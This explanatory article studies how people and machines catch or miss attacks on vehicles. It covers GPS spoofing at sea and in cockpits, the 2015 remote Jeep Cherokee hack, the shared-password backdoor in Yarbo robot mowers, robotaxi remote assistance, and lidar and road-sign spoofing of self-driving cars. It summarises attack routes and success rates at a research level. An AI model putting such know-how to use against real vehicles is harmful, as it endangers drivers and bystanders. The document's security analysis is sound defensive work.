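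On some newer airliners, the autopilot can carry out collision avoidance commands itself. Nearly all the pilots in the study obeyed the early commands, so an autopilot would have made much the same climbs and descents. The pilots made a difference after four or five commands, when they turned the commands off.

A crew able to turn down the collision avoidance system can do so whether a person or a computer flies the maneuver. An aircraft with no crew, and no software to judge whether the traffic is plausible, would respond to the tenth false command exactly as it did to the first. Its collision avoidance system would also still be working at the end of the flight, while 11 of the 30 pilots finished without a working one. This is an inference from how the pilots behaved, since Smith and colleagues didn't test such aircraft.

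### More than three hours without GPS

A ship's officer has far more time than a pilot, along with radar, charts and windows. These advantages can help very little, as they did when the ferry Marco Polo ran aground off southern Sweden with no attacker involved. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), an outdated GPS receiver stopped working at 02:00 on October 22, 2023, because its software could not handle the date. Alarms sounded on the bridge for about ten minutes, just as one officer was handing over to another. The crew acknowledged the alarms and took no further action.

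The electronic chart then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known one using speed, heading and the earlier effect of currents. Only a small marking at the side of the screen indicated this. The estimate was based on a drift of two degrees to the right, but the ship was drifting two or three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees puts a ship another 1.2 to 1.5 nautical miles to the side of its estimated position every hour. By 05:05 the ferry was on the wrong side of an island, while the chart still showed it on the planned route.

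The crew had several ways to find out that the displayed position was wrong. The ship had a second GPS receiver that worked. A recording of one radar screen shows land on both sides of the ship. The paper charts were in a drawer, and the echo sounder, which measures depth, was off. At 05:13 the ferry hit a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9. The master came up to the bridge, saw nothing wrong on the electronic chart, and continued. Eleven minutes later the ship ran aground and stayed there.

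Even then the crew thought they were adrift in deep water. When a rescue coordinator told the master by phone that the ship appeared to be on a shoal, he replied that the chart showed a depth of 30 meters. He accepted that the ship was on a shoal only after a second call, at 06:49, when the coordinator asked him to check the ship's position on a paper chart. That was almost five hours after the first alarm. Nobody was hurt, but a large amount of heavy fuel oil reached the coast.

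The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority attributed the accident to poor procedures for navigating after the loss of GPS, with the crew's reliance on a single method as a contributing cause. The crew had more warning than victims of a good spoofing attack would, since they got alarms and a label on the screen, but thick fog made their task harder by hiding the coast. Having more people on the bridge didn't help much because they all took the ship's position from the same display.

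In a near miss in Australia, the ship's pilot noticed the danger in time. *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024), from the ATSB, the country's transport accident investigators, describes the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar, whose GPS unit began giving false positions in May 2022, probably because of a faulty antenna. Here too, the people on the bridge relied solely on GPS. The pilot noticed that a navigation light on the reef was showing red and ordered a turn 200 meters from the reef, which ships normally pass at about 1,500 meters. An operator on shore had seen an unusual grounding alert for the ship but dismissed it as an error.

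### Two ships in 2025

The container ship MSC Antonia is the best-known case in which an attack may have put a ship aground. It ran onto a shoal near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on May 10, 2025, and stayed there for more than five weeks. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reported that analysts at two ship-tracking companies blamed false satellite signals. A British reporting service had warned of interference in the area the day before the grounding. The shipping company had not publicly confirmed that false signals were the cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

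Better evidence came a year later from *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), which examined the positions that ships broadcast to each other. It found the same false track near Port Sudan in January 2025, matching the Antonia's in latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about a meter. It is very likely, then, that one source of interference was active in both months and affected the Antonia. Spoofing therefore probably caused the grounding, though the study doesn't identify who ran the transmitter. The crew's part is unknown, because the study doesn't show what the officers on the bridge saw or whether they checked the radar.

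The evidence on the tanker Front Eagle is much weaker. It collided with another tanker, the Adalynn, near the Strait of Hormuz on June 17, 2025, during heavy interference, and both ships caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* says that interference "unquestionably played a role," but also that nobody had yet determined how much. Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* reports that the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a probable misjudgment aboard one of the ships and drew no link to interference. Front Eagle's owner told DW that it was a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict. HFW's *Going dark* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that Front Eagle had been spoofed several times before the collision but that the spoofing played no part in it. On this evidence,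 the collision shouldn't count as harm from an attack.

### Interference becomes routine

To measure how common spoofing at sea is, Raymaker and colleagues searched data from over 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025 for impossible movements, such as a ship appearing on land, traveling faster than 60 knots, or appearing more than 5 kilometers from where its previous course should have taken it. To separate spoofing from a single broken transmitter, they kept only areas where several ships showed such movements together. They found 31 such areas, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

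Any officer would recognize some of the false positions as wrong. Ships near Gaza, for example, appeared at an airport in Jordan, probably because the signals were meant for drones or missiles. Other false positions formed straight tracks at sea, which are easier to believe. The count is a lower bound because the method misses errors below 5 kilometers, which a crew is least likely to notice.

The problem has grown since then. HFW describes spoofing incidents in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz as too numerous to count since war broke out there in 2026. GPS interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) recounts how seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages within an hour on the night of January 29, 2026. One container ship's recorded speed briefly passed 100 knots.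 The probable source was an American military test. Visibility was good that night, and every ship reached port safely.

Aircraft nearby reported similar trouble that night. In June 2025, 13 European Union countries had complained about jamming from Russia and Belarus that endangered shipping and aviation, according to HFW. In the simulator, GPS was the most common fallback when the landing beam turned out to be false, so where interference is common, a crew may lose both an instrument and its means of checking that instrument on the same flight.

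### Seconds in a supervised car

A driver supervising a car on the highway has much less time than any of these people. *Takeover time* is the interval between a prompt to take control and the driver's first effective action. An attack may come without a prompt, so the delay that counts is longer:

delay = time to notice + takeover time

The crew of the Marco Polo took almost five hours to notice that something was wrong, and the ship was aground for the last of those hours. In the navigation study, 38 of the 40 drivers never noticed. A driver notices sudden false braking immediately, but not an attack that slowly shortens the gap to the car in front.

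The distance the car covers in the meantime is its speed multiplied by the delay. The delays below are illustrative. One second would be reasonable for a driver who is already watching with a foot near the brake, and three seconds for one who has to look up first. Eight seconds is the upper end of the estimate for the pilots' climb after the ground alarm, including the aircraft's response time.

| Delay | 50 km/h | 100 km/h | 130 km/h |
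|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 m | 28 m | 36 m |
| 3 seconds | 42 m | 83 m | 108 m |
| 8 seconds | 111 m | 222 m | 289 m |

Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the hacked car fails to respond. If both cars started at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the distances in the table are also the gaps the driver needs to avoid a crash. At 100 km/h with a gap of 50 meters, the driver has to react within 1.8 seconds, so one who takes three seconds will hit the car in front.

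A steering attack leaves the driver even less room to react. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 0.85 meters on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.4 meters per second, the slow rate in the German road-works analysis, it reaches the line in about two seconds, and an attentive driver can probably correct it. At 2 meters per second, it reaches the line in 0.4 seconds, before most people could do anything. This assumes the wheel and pedals still work, but an attacker inside the car's network may have disabled them.

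### When a person is worth having

To catch an attack, a person needs a source of information that the attacker has not corrupted, enough time to use it, and a reason to doubt the machine. The cases differ mainly in which of these was missing.

| Case | Independent reference | Time | Reason to doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False road directions | Street signs, landmarks | Minutes | Lost signal, which seemed routine | 2 of 40 noticed |
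| False glide slope | Runway lights | About a minute | Lights the wrong color | All 30 noticed |
| False ground alarm | View of the ground | Seconds | Clear weather | 10 of 30 landed at once |
| Rosco Poplar | Light on the reef | Barely enough | Red light | Ship turned away |
| Marco Polo | Radar, second receiver, paper chart | Hours | Alarms, violent shaking | Ship ran aground |

People had the most time in the two cases with the worst results, and in both they could have checked an independent reference. They didn't check it because nothing had made them suspicious enough.

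A fixed routine of checks avoids this problem, since a person who compares the chart with the radar every half hour doesn't need to suspect anything first. HFW points out that ships are already legally required to use all available means to judge the risk of a collision, with lookout and radar ahead of satellite positions, and that a crew that relied on false positions could not expect a court to reduce its liability. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the British government advised the maritime sector to plan for disrupted satellite navigation and practice the alternatives.

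## How can an attacker take control of brakes, steering or blades?

In the navigation and cockpit experiments, the attackers misled a person, who then turned the wheel or put the aircraft into a climb. To control the machine without going through a person, an attacker needs an actuator that takes commands from a computer and a way to send it commands.

### Motors that respond to software

In an older car, the steering wheel turns the front wheels through a shaft and gears, sometimes with help from a hydraulic pump. A hacker can't steer such a car, because nothing in it can move the wheels in response to a message. Electric power steering added a motor, at first only to make the steering wheel easier to turn. The motor became useful to attackers once carmakers let software command it.

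The history of car hacking in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) shows this change. In 2010, researchers at two American universities sent false messages over the internal network of a car, probably a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. They changed the speedometer display, stopped the engine and interfered with the brakes. A few years later, Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, tested newer cars and were also able to control the steering. By then some models could park themselves or nudge themselves back into their lane, which required the steering computer to accept commands over the internal network.

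Neither function makes a car driverless. A driver may use automatic parking only once a week, but the motor is connected to the network on every trip.

### From a cable to the mobile phone network

In 2013, Miller and Valasek plugged a laptop into a 2010 Toyota Prius and a 2010 Ford Escape, using the socket that the law requires so that mechanics can connect to a car's internal network. According to Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they could make the cars brake suddenly at high speed and steer into oncoming traffic. Every message on the network reaches every computer connected to it, and in most cars of that period the receiver couldn't verify who had sent it.

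Critics of the 2010 study had said that anyone with that much access could just cut a cable, and Toyota replied to the new tests that its concern was attackers outside the car. This objection is fair if the only question is whether one particular driver is in danger. The university researchers had answered it in 2011 by breaking into a car remotely in three different ways, but they didn't name the model or publish the details. Miller and Valasek decided to show a remote attack themselves, "since the manufacturers blew us off," as Miller told Scientific American.

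They compared the designs of many vehicles and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. It had many wireless connections and a simple internal network, and it fitted their budget. It also had four functions that could move the controls: cruise control that could brake to a full stop, emergency braking, lane correction and assisted parking.

Valasek and Miller first broke into the car's entertainment system, the unit with the radio and touchscreen, over the mobile phone network. This unit was also attached to both of the car's internal networks. The part they reached could not send messages to the controls, so they changed the software of a second component that could. They could then send commands to the brakes, steering and engine, because the car's layout did not keep those on a separate network.

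The driver didn't have to click on anything, and the car could be anywhere in the United States. IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a US government warning from March 2016, notes that the car was unaltered and came straight from a dealer, and that the study took several months.

### What the Jeep did at 70 miles per hour, and at 5

In July 2015, Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep at 70 mph on a highway in St. Louis while Miller and Valasek sat in a basement miles away. Greenberg knew he was taking part in a demonstration, as GBH's *NHTSA Investigating Chrysler Recall* (2015) notes. The two men turned up the stereo, ran the wipers and then disabled the transmission, so the car could no longer move forward under its own power.

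The table combines information from Valasek and Miller's paper and *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center that draws on Greenberg's article. The last column is based on which controls each attack did not affect.

| What the attackers could do | At what speed | What the driver could still do |
|---|---|---|
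| Operate the radio, air conditioning and wipers | Highway speed | Drive, with distractions |
| Disable the transmission | Highway speed | Steer and brake, then stop and restart the car |
| Stop the engine | About 5 to 10 mph at most | Steer and brake |
| Brake suddenly | About 5 to 10 mph at most | Steer |
| Disable the brakes | About 5 to 10 mph at most | Steer |
| Turn the steering wheel | Low speed, in reverse | Brake |

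(A summary by PBS News Hour has the two men killing the engine on the highway. CERT Coordination Center's version, with the transmission disabled and the engine attack confined to lower speeds, matches the paper better.)

At 70 mph, Greenberg could no longer accelerate, but he could still steer and brake. That is dangerous with a truck behind, but an alert driver can respond. The more frightening attacks worked only when the car was barely moving. This limited the harm they could do, because a car has 36 times as much kinetic energy at 60 mph as at 10 mph. Even at low speed, though, the Jeep ended up in a ditch when the researchers disabled its brakes.

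### Commands the Jeep refused

Many of the attacks used commands intended for mechanics, for example to bleed air out of the brakes. These attacks generally worked only at low speeds, because mechanics don't service a moving car at higher speeds and most of the car's computers ignored such commands above 5 to 10 mph.

The Jeep also had some protection against contradictory messages. On the Prius, Miller and Valasek could trigger the brakes by sending false collision warnings, even while the real collision system was reporting no danger, because the car acted on whichever message came more often. When they tried this on the Jeep, its brake computer detected the contradiction and switched off automatic braking. Assisted parking also shut down if it received conflicting messages. The researchers found a way around this for the steering, but it too worked only at low speed.

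Both protections depend on having a driver. A steering computer can refuse parking commands at 60 mph because a person is steering. A brake computer can switch off automatic braking when its inputs don't make sense because a person can still press the brake pedal. In a driverless car, the steering has to accept commands from a computer at every speed. If two sets of commands contradict each other, the car can't ignore both, because nothing would be controlling it. It needs a second system that can identify the genuine set, or at least bring the car safely to a stop.

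This is an inference from the Jeep's design, and designers of driverless cars may have found other ways to reject false commands. But it suggests that removing the driver takes away both a person watching the road and the simplest response to a suspicious command, which is to do nothing.

### The recall

Valasek and Miller first reported a problem to the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, in October 2014. In May 2015 they added that attackers could reach it over the mobile phone network. The company released corrected software on July 16, and Wired published its story on July 21. Three days later, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, including Ram pickups and the Dodge Viper. Valasek and Miller estimated that hundreds of thousands were actually vulnerable.

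Owners could install the software fix from a USB stick or have a dealer do it. Costa-Roberts (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler announces recall after hackers gain control of moving car*, warned that many cars could remain vulnerable because the recall was voluntary. In the short run, blocking remote access to the vehicles within the phone network mattered more. The company had this done on July 23, the day before the recall, and it required nothing from the owners. After that, an attacker had to be close to a car without the fix to take control of it.

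Fiat Chrysler also said that the hack had required "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle." Valasek and Miller wrote that it required no physical interaction at all. Both statements can be true, because the researchers needed a Jeep of their own to develop the attack but could then use it on Jeeps they had never seen. The months of work had to be done only once, so a feasibility rating that counts them again for each later victim will make the attack look harder than it is.

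The company knew of no case in which a criminal had hacked one of its vehicles remotely. (It also received a record $105 million penalty that week, but for mishandling 23 earlier recalls and not for the hack.)

### The wheel at 60 miles per hour

A year later, Miller and Valasek overcame the speed limits on their attack. Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* describes how they pressed the accelerator, disabled the brakes and turned the steering wheel by 90 degrees, all at high speed. They did the steering test at 60 mph on a remote road. In another test, the Jeep got stuck in a muddy ditch. Valasek told Wired that Greenberg would have died if they had done this to him on the highway.

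A rough calculation supports him. On a dry road, tires can push a car sideways with an acceleration of about 8 meters per second squared before they slide. A car in the middle of its lane, with 0.85 meters to spare on each side, then reaches the line in

√(2 × 0.85 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.5 seconds

plus the moment that the motor needs to turn the wheel. That is too fast for most drivers, as the German road-works team assumed when it rated this kind of fault.

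But the 2016 attack needed physical access. Miller and Valasek had a laptop plugged into the Jeep, because the recall had closed their route through the phone network. In 2015 they had broken in remotely but had only weak control at speed. They gained strong control at speed in 2016, but never showed it together with remote entry. The second test still matters because somebody who found a new way into a similar car could perhaps have combined the two. It also shows that the speed limits gave less protection than they had seemed to a year before.

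### A mower driven from Germany

Hacking the Jeep took two specialists many months. In May 2026, one researcher nearly 6,000 miles away drove a robot lawn mower onto a reporter, using access that the manufacturer had built in.

*A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how the security researcher Andreas Makris, in Germany, took control of a Yarbo robot mower in the United States. Yarbo is a brand of the Chinese company Hanyang Tech. The robot costs about $5,000, weighs more than 200 pounds, moves on tank treads and can also carry a snowblower or a leaf blower. With the owner's permission, Hollister lay down in its path. Makris drove it backward, with the blades off, until it climbed onto Hollister's chest and pinned him, then moved it away. Hollister was unhurt, but he wrote that the experiment had been less safe than he thought.

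Makris had earlier taken control of another Yarbo while it was mowing a field in upstate New York. He steered it with an onscreen joystick and could watch through its cameras. A machine built to work unattended already has the motors and connection an attacker needs, and often cameras too. The hacked Jeep exposed its position and speed, which are much less useful than a camera view for aiming at someone.

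Kaspersky's *Yarbo’s robot mower* (2026), a security company's account of the case, concludes that the mower has no hardwired feature to stop it at an obstacle, but the test shows only that nothing stopped this mower in reverse under remote control. It may well detect obstacles when it mows forward by itself. Makris says an attacker can override the safety features with the robot's own commands, and can release the emergency stop after someone has pressed it.

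Like the German road-works vehicle, the mower is slow enough for most people to step out of its way, and Hollister had to lie down to be run over. But a small child or someone asleep on the grass may not move in time, and the mower could severely injure them if its blades were turning.

### One password for every mower

Makris could do the same with other mowers because every Yarbo robot had the same administrator password. He was tracking over 11,000 robots worldwide, including about 5,400 in the United States and Europe. (Kaspersky gives a total of 6,000.) If an owner changed the password, the next software update would restore the old one. The hidden remote access survived a factory reset, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), the record through which Makris disclosed the flaw.

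A second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec, reported a related problem to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Yarbo's phone app contained the same login details for every user and robot, and anyone who extracted them could send commands to the whole fleet. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), published on June 11, reports no known case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

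Yarbo's servers checked whether a user had a valid login but not which robots that user was allowed to command, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. An attacker could therefore command anyone's robot with a login stolen from one owner or with the attacker's own login. Giving every owner a separate password would not have prevented this.

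The Jeep had similar reach, since one method worked on many vehicles, but each still had to be broken into. With the mowers, an attacker could skip that work and simply address the next machine. (What happens when one attack reaches a whole fleet is a subject of its own.)

### What Yarbo fixed, by its own account

Makris contacted Yarbo on April 12, 2026. Customer support told him that the remote access was safe, so he published his findings on May 7 without waiting for a fix. This put owners at risk, because criminals could also learn about the hole. He defended the decision by saying that Yarbo had built the access on purpose and would not remove it unless somebody shamed the company in public.

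Yarbo then reacted quickly, and on May 8 it called the core findings accurate and apologized (Yarbo, 2026). It had temporarily shut down the remote connections and reset the passwords, but it still planned to keep remote access for its own staff, with the user's permission. By the following Monday, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann had promised that robots would have no remote access unless the owner chose to install it (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*).

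In its next update, Yarbo (2026) said it had retired the old shared passwords but was still working on separate credentials for each robot. A later Yarbo notice said those credentials were in place and that users could now send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use. If that is accurate, Yarbo has fixed both the shared login and the flaw listed in the federal database.

It is hard to tell from outside whether Yarbo's account is accurate. The company has locked its robots down more tightly, which is good for security but makes it harder for owners to inspect them. Kohlmann said in May that Makris might be able to check the changes, but neither of the two later updates mentions an independent test. In July, Kaspersky still considered it unclear whether Yarbo had fixed everything. The company's claims are specific and plausible, but its support staff had also assured Makris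 that the first version was secure.

### More robots, the same year

Yarbo's mistakes were unusually bad, but other makers of home robots have made similar ones. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal found that thousands of DJI robot vacuum cleaners would follow his commands; TechSpot puts the number of DJI devices at over 10,000. In September, *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reported 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, another mower maker. Some of them let an outsider take control of a machine remotely. About 337,000 customer accounts were exposed, though the number of mowers that someone could have driven may be lower.

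The researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, over Bluetooth and without a password, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 4, 2026). Bluetooth has a short range, so an attacker would have to be nearby and could reach only a few robots at a time. The article also mentions a new database of robot flaws, most of which an attacker can exploit without touching the machine. The article rates the practical risk to most British households as small for now.

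Robot vacuum cleaners, mowers and humanoids can have almost the same security flaws, but a hacked vacuum cleaner can hardly injure anyone, while a mower can cut people and a humanoid can fall on them. A company that has only made harmless gadgets may not notice that its usual security is inadequate for a product with blades.

### Advice from a remote operator

Driverless cars have a connection that ordinary cars lack. When a robotaxi can't make sense of a situation, it can ask a person in an office for help, which is called *remote assistance*. The person's reply can affect where the car goes, so an attacker who forged the reply might affect it too.

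The arrangement got wide attention on February 4, 2026, at a US Senate hearing on self-driving cars. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, confirmed that some of the company's operators work in the Philippines but could not say how many. Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* reports that members of both parties wanted the industry to reassure them about cybersecurity, among other things.

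Peña said the operators have no steering wheel or brake pedal. The car sends a request for guidance and a person responds, but the car remains "always in charge of the dynamic driving task," meaning steering, braking and accelerating. He also said nobody can connect to a Waymo and drive it remotely.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts worried that overseas operators might work from outdated information, which could matter even if they only give advice. He also worried that foreign countries have different standards for driving licenses, which would matter much more if the operators drove the cars. He saw "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities" as well, but the reported exchange doesn't include an example of an attack, and SecureWorld cites no case of anyone hacking the system.

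In remote assistance, a person advises and the machine decides, the reverse of the usual advisory system. If Peña's description is right, someone who broke into the channel could send bad advice but could not command the brakes. The harm would depend on how well the car checks the advice against its own sensors. A car told that a blocked lane is clear should still detect the barrier. Its sensors are less likely to contradict advice to wait, so false advice could probably strand cars in traffic more easily than it could crash them. Advice about something the sensors can't confirm, such as whether the road ahead has flooded, would also be harder for the car to reject.

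SecureWorld notes that Peña's assurance doesn't explain how Waymo protects the guidance channel. He gave the senators a generic answer, that the company looks for vulnerabilities, assesses the risks and reduces them.

His statement that nobody can drive the cars remotely is good evidence that Waymo has not built a remote steering function for its staff. Leaving one out protects the cars, because an attacker can do much less with a stolen operator login. The statement is weaker evidence that an intruder couldn't take control by another route, such as a supplier's access to software updates. Fiat Chrysler had not built a remote steering function into the Jeep either, but Miller and Valasek made one using its parking aid and radio.

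## How can false signals and signs mislead a vehicle nobody has broken into?

Miller and Valasek had to get into the Jeep's computers before they could steer it. An attacker may not need to do that to mislead a self-driving car, because its sensors pick up whatever light, radio waves and printed signs reach them from the street. A false signal may make a car with intact software brake for a vehicle that isn't there. How often this would cause a crash is much less certain than laboratory success rates suggest, because a false reading has to get through several stages of software before it affects how the car moves.

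### From measurements to a command

Self-driving cars carry several kinds of sensor. Cameras record color and shape, and the software relies on them to read signs and traffic lights. *Lidar* sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to many points around the car. Radar does the same with radio waves, in less detail. Satellite navigation gives the car's rough position, and motion sensors measure how it turns and accelerates.

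In the usual design, software turns these measurements into a command in six stages:

1. *Perception* finds objects and labels them as cars, pedestrians, signs and so on.
2. *Localization* works out where the car is, often by matching sensor data against a detailed map.
3. *Tracking* links the objects in one frame, or snapshot, to those in the next, so that a cyclist counts as the same cyclist throughout.
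4. *Prediction* extends each track a few seconds into the future.
5. *Planning* picks a path and a speed.
6. *Control* converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

Most cars combine data from several sensors during perception and localization, a technique engineers call *sensor fusion*. Some newer systems replace much of this chain with a single trained model that turns camera images into a path. Others use a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text.

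### One false reading, stage by stage

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and on defenses against those attacks. They describe each attack with a *system error propagation graph*. Its nodes are attacks, errors inside the software, and physical results such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for the error to reach the next node. They also rate the nodes on properties such as how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many frames in a row it lasts, and how far from the car it appears.

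Their worked example is a ghost car. The attacker fires laser pulses at the lidar so that it records points where no object exists. For a real car to brake hard in response, all of the following must hold:

| Stage | What must hold for the ghost to survive |
|---|---|
| Lidar | The false pulses reach the sensor at the right angle and moment |
| Detection | The software takes the points for a vehicle |
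| Sensor fusion | The lidar outweighs the camera, which shows an empty road |
| Tracking | The ghost appears in most frames and moves |
| Prediction | It appears in nearly every frame, and its projected path crosses the car's |
| Planning | The traffic situation makes braking the natural response |
| Physical effect | The conflict is close, and the car is moving |

An attacker could skip tracking and prediction by putting the ghost directly in front of the car. Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult at less than 5 meters against modern equipment, because a nearby object reflects many laser points and the attacker would have to fake them all. It may be easier to create a moving ghost at a medium distance, so that prediction extends its path into the car's lane and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted conflict.

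Tracking can help either the vehicle or the attacker. It discards a false object that appears in only one frame. But it also fills in frames where an object is missing, because real objects disappear briefly behind trucks and lampposts. If a false object appears in, say, 80 percent of frames, tracking may fill in the rest.

The graph has conditions but no probabilities, so it can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often. Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs for papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 percent approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty. The survey also leaves out both car-to-car messages and systems that run on a single trained model.

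### Signs with stickers on them

For *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers printed altered road signs and drove toward them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windshield. In frames where their software detected one type of altered sign, it misread the sign as the attacker intended about 96 percent of the time. The software was only processing video, so no car acted on those readings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a sign reader in a commercial car.

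The best evidence on cars that people can buy comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to keep software from detecting a sign, then drove four 2023 and 2024 car models from best-selling brands past stop signs and speed limit signs in a rooftop parking lot. The original papers reported that the attacks worked on unfamiliar software 51.6 percent of the time on average. On the commercial cars, the overall success rate was 6.67 percent. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in every run, and the two that worked every time were both against stop signs on the same car model.

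Each combination got only three runs. An attack that works one time in three would fail all three runs about 30 percent of the time ((2/3)³), so three failures for one combination prove little. But 28 combinations that each failed three times are good evidence that the published rates don't carry over to these cars. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, however, and faster driving or worse light could change the result in either direction.

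Part of the explanation seems to be memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign stored and cleared it only after passing the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car register a sign that doesn't exist, a fake has to work only once. If *p* is the chance of success at one moment and there are *n* independent moments, then

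chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, hiding succeeds about 35 percent of the time and faking almost always. With p = 0.5, hiding succeeds only 0.1 percent of the time, while faking still succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. The true gap is smaller because moments aren't independent in practice: stickers that work at 30 meters will probably also work at 29. Still, the memory that protects a car against hidden signs also makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so we can infer little about fake signs from their low success rate.

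In these cars the sign reader only showed its result to the driver, and an attentive driver would have read the stickered signs without trouble and stopped at a stop sign anyway. A driverless car has no such backup, but it may have a map that lists the stop sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore make "no map data" a condition for sign attacks to succeed. A map helps less with a temporary sign at roadworks. Even a missed stop sign leads to a crash only if somebody is crossing at the time.

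Road markings have fewer safeguards of this kind. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which patterns that looked like dirt on the road misled lane-keeping software. In Zhang and colleagues' graph, a sustained lane detection error passes directly to planning, without a sensor fusion step that might catch it, and the car leaves the road. A driver would take the pattern for dirt and follow the road. But if the car was already drifting, someone supervising it might have only a second or two to correct the steering.

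### A pedestrian missing from the laser scan

Lidar attacks have become much more realistic. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) showed in a simulator that a fake vehicle 5 to 8 meters ahead of a car could make it brake hard. Physical tests on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h until *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), in which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car moving at 60 km/h from up to 110 meters away.

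Researchers set up equipment beside a private test road, with a pedestrian standing 2 meters from the driving lane. As a car with a lidar on its roof approached, the equipment tracked the sensor and fired invisible infrared light at it. At 60 km/h, the pedestrian was missing from the detection results in every frame between 70 and 30 meters, and in 96 percent of frames between 30 and 20 meters.

A car at that speed needs roughly 20 meters to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian had been in the lane and the car had detected him only at 20 meters, it would have traveled 8 meters during half a second of processing. At the same braking rate, it would then have hit him at nearly 40 km/h.

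The result depends on the lidar. A newer model marks its own pulses so that it can reject others. Against this sensor, the team's improved attack still hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 meters, but it succeeded only 50 percent of the time between 30 and 20 meters. Perhaps more worrying, the detection software using this sensor missed the pedestrian in about half the frames at that closer range even without an attack, so the attack may have added nothing there.

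Self-driving software wasn't controlling the car in the 60 km/h tests. For that, the team used a small experimental vehicle with an older lidar and Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the dummy at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the team created a ghost wall, and the vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. On their project page, Sato and colleagues explain that they chose 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. So they have shown the sensor attack at high speed and the collision at low speed, but never both together. (The same gap separated the Jeep's two demonstrations.)

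Infrared light doesn't hide anything from a person, so an attentive driver would have seen the pedestrian, braked for the dummy and driven through the ghost wall. These are the clearest cases in which a driver would have prevented the harm. Sato and colleagues' equipment needs only a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. A camera could make up for the missing driver if the software gave enough weight to the camera's data.

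Radar attacks can also add, move or hide objects, according to Zhang and colleagues. To hide an object, the attacker has to overwhelm the receiver with a strong signal, which gets harder with distance. The graphs for the two main attacks are based on a system that relies on radar alone. But because radar often controls automatic emergency braking, such an attack could affect ordinary cars even when the driver has no other automation switched on.

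### A car in the wrong place

Lidar also helps a vehicle find its position by matching a scan of its surroundings against a map or earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for how easily false laser points can disrupt that matching. The paper uses the score to plan attacks and reports the first real-world attack on the positioning of a lidar-equipped robot traveling a long distance.

False satellite signals are the better-known way to shift a vehicle's estimated position. Self-driving cars are harder to mislead with them than the drivers in the Budapest simulator, because most of these cars combine satellite positions with motion sensors, lidar and cameras. A sudden jump in the satellite position would conflict with the other readings, so the attacker has to start with a small error and increase it without interruption. Zhang and colleagues write that control is often accurate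 only to within meters.

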